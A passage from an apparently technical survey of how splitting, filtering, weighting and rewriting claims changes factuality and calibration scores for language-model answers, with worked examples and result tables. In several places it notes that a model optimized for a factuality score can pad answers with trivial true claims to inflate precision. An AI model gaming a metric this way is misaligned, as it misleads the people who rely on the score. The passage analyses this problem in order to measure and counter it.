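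Suppose the list contains "Mara Lind is a person", "Mara Lind was elected to the city council" and "Mara Lind was elected to the city council in 1987". The last claim entails the other two and has the highest weight, so only that claim is kept. She was elected in 1989, so precision falls from two thirds to zero. Removing repeats this way favors the most specific version of a fact, so accuracy will tend to fall, and a signal that gives all the versions similar scores will look more overconfident.

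Core can also change the size of claims. When the list contains a merged claim and its two parts, Core keeps the merged claim instead of the parts if the merged claim's probability is lower than the product of the parts' probabilities. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model output containing three claims: that a coin landed heads, that it landed tails, and that it landed both. The two separate claims would give a precision of 50%, but Core keeps the merged claim, which is impossible, so precision is zero.

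The table shows precision for Mistral-7B before and after Core. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results.

| Topic and measure | Ordinary | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% → 61.3% | 84.8% → 29.6% | 80.6% → 14.5% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% |
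| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% |

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues put errors into good biographies and then padded them with sentences from the fine-tuned models. Adding fewer than ten of these sentences could give a corrupted biography a higher FActScore than the clean version. With Core, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the clean ones.

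The effect on ordinary answers was much smaller, between 0.4 and 12.1 percentage points across all the settings tested. So padding is a serious problem when someone is optimizing a model for the score, but probably a modest one otherwise. These experiments measured precision without using confidence scores, so they don't show how much Core would change an ECE.

The stock claims can also hide a model's mistakes. The list for biographies includes "X is famous" and "X is a star", but about a quarter of the people in the dataset belong to its rarest group. If a model wrongly calls one of them famous, Core leaves that claim out of the count.

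### Weighting claims by importance

Core's weights measure how surprising a claim is, not how much it matters. Someone's shoe size is hard to guess if all you know is that they are a person, but few readers of a biography need it.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that when answers got the key information wrong, their precision was low over the first few claims but rose as the answers went on. If every claim counts equally, an answer that names the wrong inventor and then makes nine true statements about the invention has 90% precision, even though it fails to answer the question. The paper also tries weights that fall steadily with a claim's rank, but cautions that a higher-ranked claim often isn't strictly more important than the next one.

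*MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong commercial models each write a reference answer, and gives a claim more weight the more of these answers mention it. This could cause a problem for calibration if confidence also relies on agreement between answers. Claims that most models mention would then tend to have both high confidence and high weight, so the weighted ECE would reflect little about calibration on doubtful claims.

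Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, ask a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. They rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1 and combine the two:

$$\text{imp}(f) = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}.$$

With α and β both 0.5, a fact rated 5 for relevance and 4 for salience has an importance of 0.875. Jafari and colleagues apply these weights to facts from reference documents to measure recall, the share of those facts that an answer covers. They found that models generally cover the most important facts better than the full set of relevant facts.

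The same weights could go into ECE. If *W_b* is the total weight of the claims in bin *b* and *W* is the total weight of all claims, then

$$\text{ECE}_w = \sum_b \frac{W_b}{W}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_w(b) - \text{conf}_w(b)\bigr|,$$

where accuracy and confidence are weighted averages. In the example with ten substantive and ten trivial claims, giving each trivial claim a tenth of the weight of a substantive one raises the ECE from 0.155 to 0.27. Choosing the weights is still a matter of judgement, and a model that rates importance can make mistakes of its own.

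### Repeats and the effective sample size

Repeated claims make a standard confidence interval too narrow, just as over-splitting does. Accuracy, ECE and AUROC also change if only some claims are repeated, because each repeated fact counts more than once.

For claims that are related without being identical, statisticians use the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if labels in the same answer are no more alike than labels from different answers, and 1 if every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. With *n* claims and *m* claims per answer, the effective number of independent claims is

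$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, Llama 4's biographies contained 7,972 objective claims, about 16 per biography, and 68.6% of them were accurate. The table shows how the 95% interval for this accuracy would change with ρ, assuming answers of equal length.

| ρ | Effective number of claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,972 | ± 1.0 points |
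| 0.1 | about 3,200 | ± 1.6 points |
| 0.3 | about 1,450 | ± 2.4 points |

The values of ρ are only illustrations. Bouchard and colleagues don't give intervals for their ECE and AUROC figures, so it is hard to tell which small differences between signals are real.

Dependence between claims also tends to raise ECE. ECE averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so random gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. In a bin of 100 independent claims that each have a score and a true probability of 0.8, accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average, by chance alone. If the 100 claims are 20 independent facts with five versions each, the average difference is about 0.07, so repeated claims can raise the ECE of even a perfectly calibrated signal.

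### Pooling claims or averaging answers

When some answers produce more claims than others, it matters whether each claim or each answer has equal weight. Suppose an answer about a famous person contains 40 claims, 90% of them correct, an answer about an obscure person contains 10 claims, 50% correct, and every claim has a score of 0.8.

If all 50 claims are pooled, 82% are correct and the ECE is 0.02. If the two answers are weighted equally, accuracy is 70% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Calculating an ECE for each answer and averaging the two gives 0.20, because the underconfidence in one answer no longer cancels the overconfidence in the other.

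For accuracy, the difference between the two methods is

$$\text{pooled} - \text{per-answer} = \frac{\text{Cov}(n_i, a_i)}{\bar n},$$

where *n_i* is the number of claims in answer *i*, *a_i* is its accuracy and *n̄* is the average number of claims. The methods agree if accuracy is unrelated to the number of claims. A decomposer that splits the famous person's answer into 80 claims instead of 40, with the same accuracy, would raise the pooled figure to 86% and leave the per-answer figure at 70%.

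FActScore averages over answers, whereas claim-level ECE normally pools all the claims, so long and densely factual answers have more influence. Calculating a separate ECE for each answer would produce mostly noise when answers are short, because most bins would contain only one or two claims. Weighting each claim by 1/*n_i*, where *n_i* is the number of claims in its answer, and then pooling the claims gives every answer equal influence without this problem.

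### Filters for claims that can't be verified

Some statements have no correctness label because no evidence could settle them. Song, Kim and Iyyer (*VERISCORE*, 2024) give the example of an answer that compares the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. FActScore and SAFE try to extract claims from everything, and a verifier will usually mark such a comparison as unsupported. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, defined as those that describe a single event or state and that reliable outside sources could confirm. It works sentence by sentence and ignores advice, fiction and personal opinions.

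How much of an answer is counted depends on the task. For GPT-4's answers, VeriScore extracted an average of 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of nonfiction books, 2.08 from biographies, 0.92 from answers to general chatbot requests and 0.03 from stories. A calibration score pooled across these tasks would mostly reflect the factual ones.

Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The problems they found in SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping claims about a museum called Longwood House, the first being that it is a place. SAFE has a relevance filter, but Song and colleagues found that it removed 11% of 211 claims in a small test, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

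A verifier may fail to find evidence about a claim even if the claim is verifiable in principle. When human annotators checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against search results, they marked 55% as supported, 2.8% as contradicted and 42.2% as inconclusive. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 of the inconclusive claims. They confirmed one and found weak evidence against another.

The treatment of inconclusive claims can reverse a conclusion about calibration. VeriScore groups them with the contradicted claims, so 176 of the 320 claims (55%) count as correct. Excluding them would leave 185 claims, and the same 176 would be 95% of those. If the model had given every claim a confidence of 0.8, it would look overconfident by 0.25 under VeriScore's rule and underconfident by 0.15 with the inconclusive claims excluded.

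More recent work still uses VeriScore's approach. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, starts from the same definition of a verifiable claim, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. Bouchard and colleagues instead extract all the claims and then use a language model to remove subjective ones. This filter removed about 26% of Llama 4's biography claims but only 3% of its science and geography claims, as calculated from the average number of claims per answer. Differences in calibration between the two sets of questions may therefore come partly from the filter.

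### Do filters remove the low-confidence claims?

A model often hedges when it is unsure, for example by writing that someone "may have studied in Paris". A filter that treats hedged statements as unverifiable could remove many low-confidence claims from the reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence in each bin.

Filtering out hedged claims could raise or lower ECE. Suppose a model makes ten plain claims with a score of 0.9, eight of them correct, and ten hedged claims with a score of 0.4, four of them correct. The ECE for all 20 claims is 0.05 and the AUROC is 0.71. Without the hedged claims, the ECE is 0.10 and the AUROC is 0.5, because the filter removes the model's best-calibrated claims and leaves only claims with the same score. If only one hedged claim were correct, the full ECE would be 0.20, and removing the hedged claims would halve it.

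A filter leaves the accuracy at a given score unchanged only if

$$P(Z = 1 \mid S = p,\ \text{kept}) = P(Z = 1 \mid S = p).$$

This holds if the filter is equally likely to remove correct and incorrect claims that have the same score. The points in the diagram then stay where they are, apart from random error, and only the number of claims behind each point changes. It fails if hedged claims are wrong more often than other claims with the same score, because removing them would raise the measured accuracy at that score.

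Existing filters may not work this way. VeriScore excludes advice, fiction and opinion, and a hedged statement about where someone studied is none of these. Bouchard and colleagues classify claims only after decomposition, which may already have removed the hedge. If so, the claim stays in the list in a stronger form than the model gave it. The confidence signal may not match the model's wording either, since resampled answers can disagree about a sentence that sounds certain.

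VeriScore doesn't use confidence scores, and Bouchard and colleagues report claim-level calibration only for objective claims, so neither study measures how much its filter changes calibration. A direct test would also score and label the removed claims, rewriting them without hedges where necessary, and compare the calibration diagrams with and without them.

### Missing claims

A claim missing from the list can't count as an error. Sometimes the decomposer misses a statement the model made. Bouchard and colleagues checked 15 answers by hand and found only three missing claims, compared with 410 extracted ones.

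Three missing claims out of 413 are too few to matter much. If a share *m* of all the claims is missing and the rest have an ECE of *E*, the ECE for the complete list lies between (1 − *m*)*E* − *m* and (1 − *m*)*E* + *m*, provided the bins stay the same. With three claims missing and an ECE of 0.12 for the rest, the range is 0.112 to 0.126. If a quarter of the claims were missing, the ECE could be anywhere from zero to 0.34.

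Facts the model never mentioned are harder to deal with. Suppose a model could state ten facts with 95% confidence and ten with 50% confidence, but writes down only the first ten. Its ECE covers only those ten. A model that gives longer answers may state all 20 and get a worse ECE, even if its confidence is just as reliable on the same facts. Leaving out doubtful facts can be sensible, but the two ECEs then cover different kinds of claims.

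Recall measures try to account for what is missing. VeriScore sets a target *K*, the median number of claims that all the tested models produced for the same kind of task, and divides the number of supported claims by *K*, up to a maximum of 1. It then combines this recall with precision:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

For biographies, *K* was 26. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.58 and an F₁ of 0.65. If the model adds 11 trivial claims that the extractor accepts and the verifier supports, precision rises to 0.84, recall to 1 and F₁ to 0.91, although the answer covers no more of the subject. *Only Say What You Know* sets *K* to the median number of supported claims, which is a lower target whenever models make mistakes. Results from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable, even though both call their metric VeriScore.

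Jafari and colleagues criticize targets of this kind for depending on the models under test. They instead extract facts from retrieved documents and check how many appear in the answer. On a set of varied writing tasks, GPT-4o-mini's answers covered 7.2% of these facts, while the documents supported 33.4% of the claims it made. Confidence scores for those claims, however well calibrated, would not cover the missing facts. A researcher could prompt the model to estimate how likely each missing fact is to be true, mixing in false statements so that rating everything as true would not look well calibrated.

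### When trivial claims should count

A good argument against filtering out trivial claims is that they are part of the model's answer. If a system shows readers a score beside every claim, the scores for trivial claims should be right too. A signal that gives "Mara Lind is a person" a score of 0.5 has a fault that a filter would hide. Whether a claim is trivial also depends on the reader, since someone who has never heard of a country may want to know which continent it is in.

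Equal weights are therefore appropriate for describing the claims a particular system displays, provided the decomposer is the one the system will use. They are less useful for comparing confidence signals, because a signal can gain a large advantage on claims that nobody doubts. For that comparison, it is better to remove repeats and report substantive claims separately. Someone measuring performance on a typical question should give every answer the same total weight, while someone relying on an answer for a decision should give more weight to claims where a mistake would do more harm. If claims are rewarded in training, the case for a filter like Core's is much stronger, because the model can learn to produce whichever claims earn the most reward.

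Researchers should choose the weights before they see the results. In the example with ten substantive and ten trivial claims, the same model has an ECE of 0.30 or 0.155 depending on the weights. Publishing both figures would show readers how much of the apparent calibration comes from trivial claims.

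## Lost context and dropped qualifiers

Leaving words out of a claim can make it more or less likely to be true. The claim that Mara Lind was elected to the city council in 1987 is false because she won her seat in 1989, but it becomes true without the year. Leaving "reportedly" out of "she reportedly began as a nurse" makes the claim less likely to be true, because there may be such reports even if she was never a nurse.

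### Weaker, stronger and different claims

Entailment determines the direction of the change. For an original statement *O* and a shortened claim *C*,

$$O \Rightarrow C \;\text{ gives }\; P(C) \ge P(O), \qquad C \Rightarrow O \;\text{ gives }\; P(C) \le P(O).$$

Dropping a qualifier can make a claim more or less likely to be true, depending on the qualifier. If a claim says someone was elected in 1987, leaving out the year can't make it less likely to be true, because anyone elected in 1987 was elected. Dropping "about" from "left office in about 1995" can't make that claim more likely to be true, since a departure in exactly 1995 also fits the original wording.

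Sometimes neither the original sentence nor the shortened claim entails the other. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, "excluding overseas departments". Without those three words, the claim includes the overseas departments, so if the original is right, the shortened claim's figure is too low. But if a model had taken the total for the whole country and added the exclusion by mistake, the original would be wrong and the shortened claim right.

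The rule for dates also has exceptions. Leaving out a date or place usually makes a claim with "no", "all", "only" or a superlative broader and easier to refute. For example, "She held no office in 1987" doesn't entail "She held no office", and the youngest councillor in 1987 may not be the youngest ever.

The table shows the usual effects. Its last column assumes that the confidence signal is agreement among resampled answers.

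| Words left out | Remaining claim | Chance of being true | Likely effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in 1987" | She was elected to the city council. | Same or higher | Rises, since answers with other years also support it |
| "reportedly" | She began as a nurse. | Usually lower | Little change if other answers repeat the story |
| "about" | She served until 1995. | Same or lower | Falls if other answers give nearby years |
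| "some" | The councillors resigned. | Same or lower | Little change if the comparison overlooks "some" |
| "if the law changes" | She will run again. | Usually lower | Falls if other answers keep the condition |
| "excluding overseas departments" | France has a population of 64.5 million. | Higher or lower | Falls if other answers give the full total |

Calibration suffers when the share of true claims and the confidence in them change by different amounts. Suppose a model writes 100 statements with an exact year, 60 of them true, and 100 with an approximate year, 90 of them true. It scores each statement in the first group 0.6 and each in the second 0.9, so the ECE is zero and the AUROC is 0.70. A decomposer then removes the exact years from the first group, which makes 90 of those claims true, and removes "about" from the second, which leaves only 60 true. If each claim keeps the score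 of its original statement, the ECE rises to 0.30 and the AUROC falls to 0.30, well below the 0.50 expected by chance. Rescoring the first group at 0.9 and the second at 0.6 would restore the original figures.

The average score and the average accuracy are both 75% throughout this example, so a comparison of averages wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Removing a hedge

Hedges need separate treatment because they express the model's own uncertainty. If the model writes that Mara Lind "may have studied in Paris" and the decomposer extracts "Mara Lind studied in Paris", the extracted claim omits the uncertainty that the reader saw in the answer.

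Suppose a model writes 20 sentences, each saying that a different person "may have" studied in Paris, and eight of them did. If the decomposer drops "may have" and a confidence signal scores the resulting claims at 0.7, the signal will look overconfident by 0.3. But a reader who took "may have" to mean about a 40% chance would have got the right impression from the original answer. The overconfidence comes from the decomposer and the signal, not from the model's wording.

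Keeping the hedge in the claim creates a different problem, because accuracy would then depend mostly on how the verifier interprets "may". A lenient verifier could accept all 20 sentences because nothing rules the studies out, while a strict one could reject every sentence without a source that mentions Paris.

A better approach is to remove the hedge from the claim but record it as evidence about confidence. The verifier can then check whether the person studied in Paris, and the researcher can compare the result with the strength of the hedge. "May have" has no fixed numerical meaning, but a researcher can count how often a model's "may have" statements turn out to be true. In this example, 40% of them do.

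"Reportedly" is harder to handle because it can both express doubt and assert that a report exists. The decomposer must produce a claim about either the report or the nursing career, and these claims need different evidence and can have quite different probabilities.

### Pronouns, shared names and missing circumstances

A verifier can't check "She served until 1995" without knowing who "she" is. Song and colleagues point out that this often isn't a problem for FActScore because it checks every claim in a biography against one preselected Wikipedia article. A verifier that searches the web needs more context. One claim their annotators couldn't settle was about a systematic review published in a journal in 2019 but didn't identify the review.

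The usual remedy is decontextualization, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the source answer. The simplest form replaces a pronoun with a name, but several people may share that name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, and a claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A verifier given only the name could accept the claim based on an article about a different Ann Jansson.

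A claim can also name the right person but omit the context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. A decomposer might extract only "John Smith supports government regulations". A verifier could then find that he opposes regulations on AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, even though this evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

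In this example, Metropolitansky and Larson treat the longer version as entailing the shorter one, so the shorter claim should be at least as likely to be true. But a verifier may read the shorter claim as a statement about Smith's views in general, which is a stronger claim. The entailment rule holds only if the verifier interprets the shorter claim the same way as the person who compared it with the original.

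One method judges missing context by its effect on the verdict. It writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, then retrieves evidence for each version separately. Missing context is a problem if one version is supported and the other isn't. Even when the verdicts match, the original claim can be supported by evidence about the wrong subject. A claim that Miller "has been described as an architect" could find support in an article about a building architect, when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and the Trump administration's immigration policies.

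### How much context to add

Adding every available detail would identify Ann Jansson, but it would also create more to check. Gunjal and Durrett propose two criteria for what they call a molecular fact. The first, decontextuality, requires the rewritten claim to have the same meaning on its own as the original had in its context. The second, minimality, favors the rewrite that the largest number of documents would support:

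$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |\mathcal{E}(m)|,$$

where *M* is the set of rewrites that preserve the meaning and *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support *m*. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is therefore better than a description that includes her date of birth and former club, since few articles about her give all those details.

The method approximates these criteria in two stages, without counting documents. GPT-4 Turbo first identifies the claim's main subject and determines from its own knowledge whether several people or things share the name. If so, it chooses a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession, birth year or location. It then rewrites the claim using that type of detail and the source answer. The method assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous, and it can miss a namesake that the model has no information about.

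SAFE, the search-based checker, has a simpler revision step. After splitting the answer into claims, it prompts a language model to use the answer to replace vague references in each claim, one at a time. Gunjal and Durrett compared this step with their own method, a general prompt for adding context, and the original atomic claims. They used 726 claims from machine-written biographies of people with shared names, and gave the verifier Wikipedia pages for the different people with each name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page.

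| Version of the claim | Average words | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| General prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| SAFE revision | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Every form of rewriting helped, but the verifier still accepted most of the false claims. In a separate human check of 25 claims, 52% of the molecular versions were both clear and minimal, compared with 24% of SAFE's revisions and 16% of the general prompt's. SAFE's revisions never added too much, but 76% remained ambiguous. With only 25 claims, each one changes these figures by four percentage points.

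Shared names can also distort a calibration measurement. The error breakdown implies that about 84% of the 726 claims were true, but the verifier accepted about 95% of the atomic versions and 89% of the molecular ones. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have looked underconfident by about 11 percentage points on the atomic claims and 5 on the molecular claims.

Adding detail also left more true claims without a supporting document. These made up 4.8% of all claims in the molecular versions, up from 1.8% in the atomic ones.

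### When added details hide the error

Adding detail to a claim can make it harder to tell which part of an answer is wrong. Gunjal and Durrett tested this with 812 claims from answers ChatGPT wrote by early 2024. They split the answers into atomic facts and rewrote each fact using either SAFE's revision step or the general prompt. They looked for rewritten claims that entailed both the original fact and another atomic fact from the same answer.

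One atomic fact, for instance, gave 2018 as the release date of the album *Blackpink in Your Area*. The rewritten version also described the album as a compilation. For cases like this, a language model wrote an evidence article that supported all the other facts in the answer but left out the added detail. If the verifier accepted the atomic fact but rejected the rewritten claim, the added detail had caused it to reject a claim with the correct release date.

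This happened for 3.9% of claims with SAFE's revision and 13.4% with the general prompt. Some of the additions were necessary, such as specifying that a tax deadline applied in the United States. After removing these cases by hand, Gunjal and Durrett concluded that 1.7% of SAFE's rewrites and 9.6% of the general prompt's rewrites contained too much information.

If each answer has 15 claims and the problems occur independently, 23% of answers would contain at least one such rewrite at SAFE's rate and 78% at the general prompt's rate. But the evidence articles were written to expose the problem, so the results show how many rewrites could hide an error's location. Fewer would probably do so with ordinary evidence. The experiment also left out the molecular method, so it doesn't show whether that method avoids the problem.

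An identifying detail can also be false, and decomposers often add the same detail to many claims. If a decomposer gives Mara Lind the wrong middle name in all 20 claims of her biography, a strict verifier could reject all 20. Confidence in the claims might not fall as much as their measured accuracy, partly because extra words can raise a claim's average token probability.

### Checking a claim together with its context

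In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) give the verifier both a short claim and a version with added context, and ask it to judge only the short claim. The verifier can then use a detail from the added context to identify the subject without checking whether the detail is true.

One example is about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. FActScore's verifier accepted "He began his wrestling career", but rejected a version that replaced "He" with Guerrera's name and an alias, because the alias belonged to a different wrestler. DnDScore accepted the claim despite the wrong alias. Context can also expose a false claim. The verifier accepted a claim that "the sitcom" had featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor, but rejected it once the context identified the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*.

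Wanner and colleagues tested the method on biographies that 12 language models had written for the FActScore study in 2023. They used one prompt to produce both versions of each claim, with an average of 36 claims per biography. The same answers received very different scores:

| What the verifier judged | Claims supported |
|---|---|
| Short claim alone | 35.9% |
| Claim rewritten with context | 47.7% |
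| Short claim, with the rewritten version as context | 51.6% |

Using the rewritten claim instead of the short one changed about 19% of the verdicts, about 16% from false to true and about 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun. When the verifier judged the short claim with the rewritten version as context, 16.5% of verdicts changed to true and 0.5% to false.

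The order of the steps also mattered. DnDScore rose to 61.5% when Wanner and colleagues added context to each sentence before splitting it, but this order can produce the same background fact repeatedly. For example, several sentences in a biography of Quentin Tarantino could each yield the claim that he is an American filmmaker. Under ordinary FActScore verification, removing repeats with Core lowered the score for this order from 44.6% to 40.9%.

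The share of supported claims can rise without the verdicts becoming more accurate, because a verifier may treat the added context as evidence even if that context came from the same unreliable answer. The examples show that DnDScore can correct some mistakes, but measuring its accuracy requires comparing its verdicts with human labels.

The choice of verifier can by itself reverse a conclusion about calibration. A model that gave every short claim a score of 0.5 would look overconfident by 0.14 if the verifier judged the claims without context, but underconfident by 0.02 if the verifier had the context. The confidence score should therefore be based on the same claim and context that the verifier receives. Otherwise, the score may be for a claim about an unidentified "he", while the verifier's label is for a claim about Fuerza Guerrera.

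### Keeping qualifiers in the claim

VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, keeps "all necessary modifiers" in each claim, such as times and places, to avoid losing qualifiers. For example, it would keep "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as one claim, although the verifier must check three parts.

Some statements have to stay whole because they assert a connection between their parts. One example from Song and colleagues is the statement that a championship victory solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence of the victory and of his reputation wouldn't show that the victory solidified the reputation.

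The disadvantage, as with any merged claim, is that one wrong detail makes the whole claim count as wrong. If the claim about Huang founding NVIDIA got the year wrong, VeriScore would give no credit for naming the right founder, company and place.

TriQua keeps the qualifiers attached but counts them separately. It represents the main statement as a base triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches each qualifier with a label. For the population of France, the base triple is "France, has population of, 64.5 million", with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion of the overseas departments. A qualifier can give a time, place, cause, sequence, source, condition or other restriction, but it must modify the base triple, not another qualifier.

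The verifier checks the complete fact against retrieved evidence. If the fact lacks support, the verifier marks the wrong part. The base triple and each qualifier count as one unit, and TriQua counts repeated units only once:

$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{supported units}}{\text{all units}}.$$

Liu and colleagues' example also states that France is in Europe. The two sentences contain four units, so if only the year is wrong, the score is 0.75. VeriScore extracts two claims from the same text, so its score would be 0.5.

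Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study and compared its scores with the FActScores from the human annotations. They repeated the test with five language models, including Qwen3.5 and GLM-5, and compared TriQua with VeriScore and RefChecker, an earlier system that uses triples without qualifiers. The table gives the range across the five models, with average error as the difference from the human score in percentage points.

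| Method | Correlation with human scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.86–0.90 | 8.5–10.1 |
| VeriScore | 0.88–0.89 | 8.7–9.0 |
| TriQua | 0.89–0.91 | 7.9–8.5 |
| TriQua without partial credit | 0.88–0.90 | 9.2–10.1 |
| TriQua with repeats counted | 0.89–0.90 | 8.2–8.8 |

TriQua had the smallest average error with all five models, although RefChecker ranked the biographies slightly better with three of them. The last two rows are ablations, in which Liu and colleagues removed one feature at a time to measure its contribution.

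Partial credit accounts for TriQua's advantage over VeriScore. Without it, TriQua had a larger error than VeriScore with all five models. But the comparison favors methods that give credit for small units, because the human scores also count small facts separately. A reader who needs the complete statement to be true may prefer VeriScore's stricter rule.

Counting repeats made a smaller difference. For a sentence about two trophies that Ronaldo won while playing for Corinthians, TriQua may attach "played for Corinthians" to both trophies. Without the correction for repeats, this would count as four units, though the sentence contains only three pieces of information.

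### Faithful claims and self-contained claims

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the extracted facts followed from the source text and whether a reader could understand each fact on its own. They used answers from biographies and from LongFact, with Qwen3.5 and GLM-5 as judges. All three systems did well on biographies, where the source entailed more than 99% of the facts. The differences were larger on LongFact. Each cell gives Qwen3.5's figure first, then GLM-5's.

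| System | Entailed by the source | Understandable alone |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 92.9% / 90.6% | 91.3% / 92.4% |
| VeriScore | 97.0% / 95.7% | 98.0% / 96.8% |
| TriQua | 98.5% / 98.1% | 95.4% / 94.2% |

VeriScore produced the claims that were easiest to understand alone, but it sometimes added context that the source didn't contain. TriQua stayed closer to the source but left more references unresolved. Researchers studying calibration would have to decide which mistake is worse. Unsupported context can change what a claim asserts, while an unresolved reference can make a claim impossible to check or cause it to be checked against the wrong evidence.

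The same judges found that TriQua rarely attached qualifiers incorrectly, with harmful mistakes in 1.1% to 1.3% of the biography facts and 1.6% to 2.2% of the LongFact facts. The two judges agreed only moderately about which facts had mistakes, so these rates are approximate.

TriQua did less well in a test with short statements and evidence supplied in advance. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, its F1 was 85.9%, compared with 86.2% when the model checked each statement without splitting it. With a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the scores were 83.5% and 87.6%. TriQua rejected a whole statement if any part of it failed, and Liu and colleagues found this rule sometimes too strict.

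TriQua's instructions also treat hedges and attributions differently from other qualifiers. They keep "may" and "can" in the relation, so a statement that someone may have studied in Paris remains just as hard to label. For attributions, they make the reporting itself the main fact. If a source estimates a population, the verifier checks whether the source made that estimate, so a correct label doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

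### A probability for each qualifier

TriQua measures factuality and doesn't produce confidence scores. It would be useful to have a probability for each qualifier, since a model may be sure that Mara Lind was elected but unsure about the year. For a base triple *B* and qualifiers *q₁*, …, *q_m*, the probability that the complete fact is true is

$$P(B, q_1, \dots, q_m) = P(B)\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(q_i \mid B, q_1, \dots, q_{i-1}).$$

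Each qualifier needs a probability conditional on the base triple, because an election that never happened has no year. Suppose nine of ten resampled answers state that Mara Lind was elected to the city council, and six of those nine give the year as 1987. The base triple, that she was elected to the council, scores 0.9, and the year scores 6/9, or about 0.67. Multiplying them gives 0.6 for the complete fact.

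The correctness labels have to follow the same rule, so a researcher should test the year's calibration only on facts with a true base triple. If the signal gave the year a score of 0.6, the probability for the complete fact, it would look underconfident on these cases even if it were perfectly calibrated on complete facts.

This works for an election date, which adds information to a statement that is meaningful without it. But an exclusion or a condition determines what the base triple means. "Excluding overseas departments" is neither true nor false by itself, and the population figure may be right only with the exclusion. It makes more sense to give the figure and the exclusion a single score, the probability that the population is 64.5 million under that definition.

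Exceptions raise the same problem. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an answer makes claims that some of its source documents support and others contradict. Liu and colleagues note that a statement with exceptions may score differently depending on whether the decomposer extracts one qualified claim or several simpler ones. Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two list people who shouldn't be vaccinated. Because the method counts partial support as support, all four can support a single claim that recommends vaccination with those exceptions. If the decomposer extracts "everyone should get vaccinated" as a separate claim, two documents support it and two contradict it, even though the answer included the exceptions.

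Separate probabilities would therefore require a decomposer that distinguishes added information from conditions and exceptions, and a verdict for each part. TriQua's verifier already marks the wrong part of an unsupported fact, but the method finds the affected units by matching text, which could go wrong if the same words occur in two units. The biography test contained 2,057 qualifiers, which may be enough to measure their calibration overall, but perhaps not for each type.

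## How each confidence signal reads a rewritten claim

A decomposer's claims are new text, so they have no probabilities from when the model wrote its answer. Each claim's confidence score has to come from the words of the original answer, from other answers to the same question, or from asking a new question about the claim. Splitting the answer affects the score differently in each case.

### Tracing a claim back to the answer's words

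A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Those probabilities apply to the words of the source answer, not to a claim rewritten from it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore matched each claim to the words it came from. They used GPT-4 to split a biography into claims, then gave a language model one claim and its source sentence and asked it to list the words in the sentence that help to derive the claim. For "Mara Lind was elected in 1987", the list would be "Mara", "Lind", "was", "elected", "in" and "1987".

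A low probability for one of these words can have three causes. The model may be undecided about which kind of fact to state next, about how to word it, or about the fact itself. Only the last is a reason to doubt the claim. Fadeeva and colleagues' measure, Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), tries to isolate it. At each position it takes the ten most likely words, puts each in place of the word the model wrote, and uses an inference model to compare the two versions. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same statement in other words. One that contradicts it counts as a rival version of the fact. A neutral alternative counts as a different kind of statement, and CCP leaves it out:

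$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\,\text{entails}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\,\text{entails or contradicts}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}.$$

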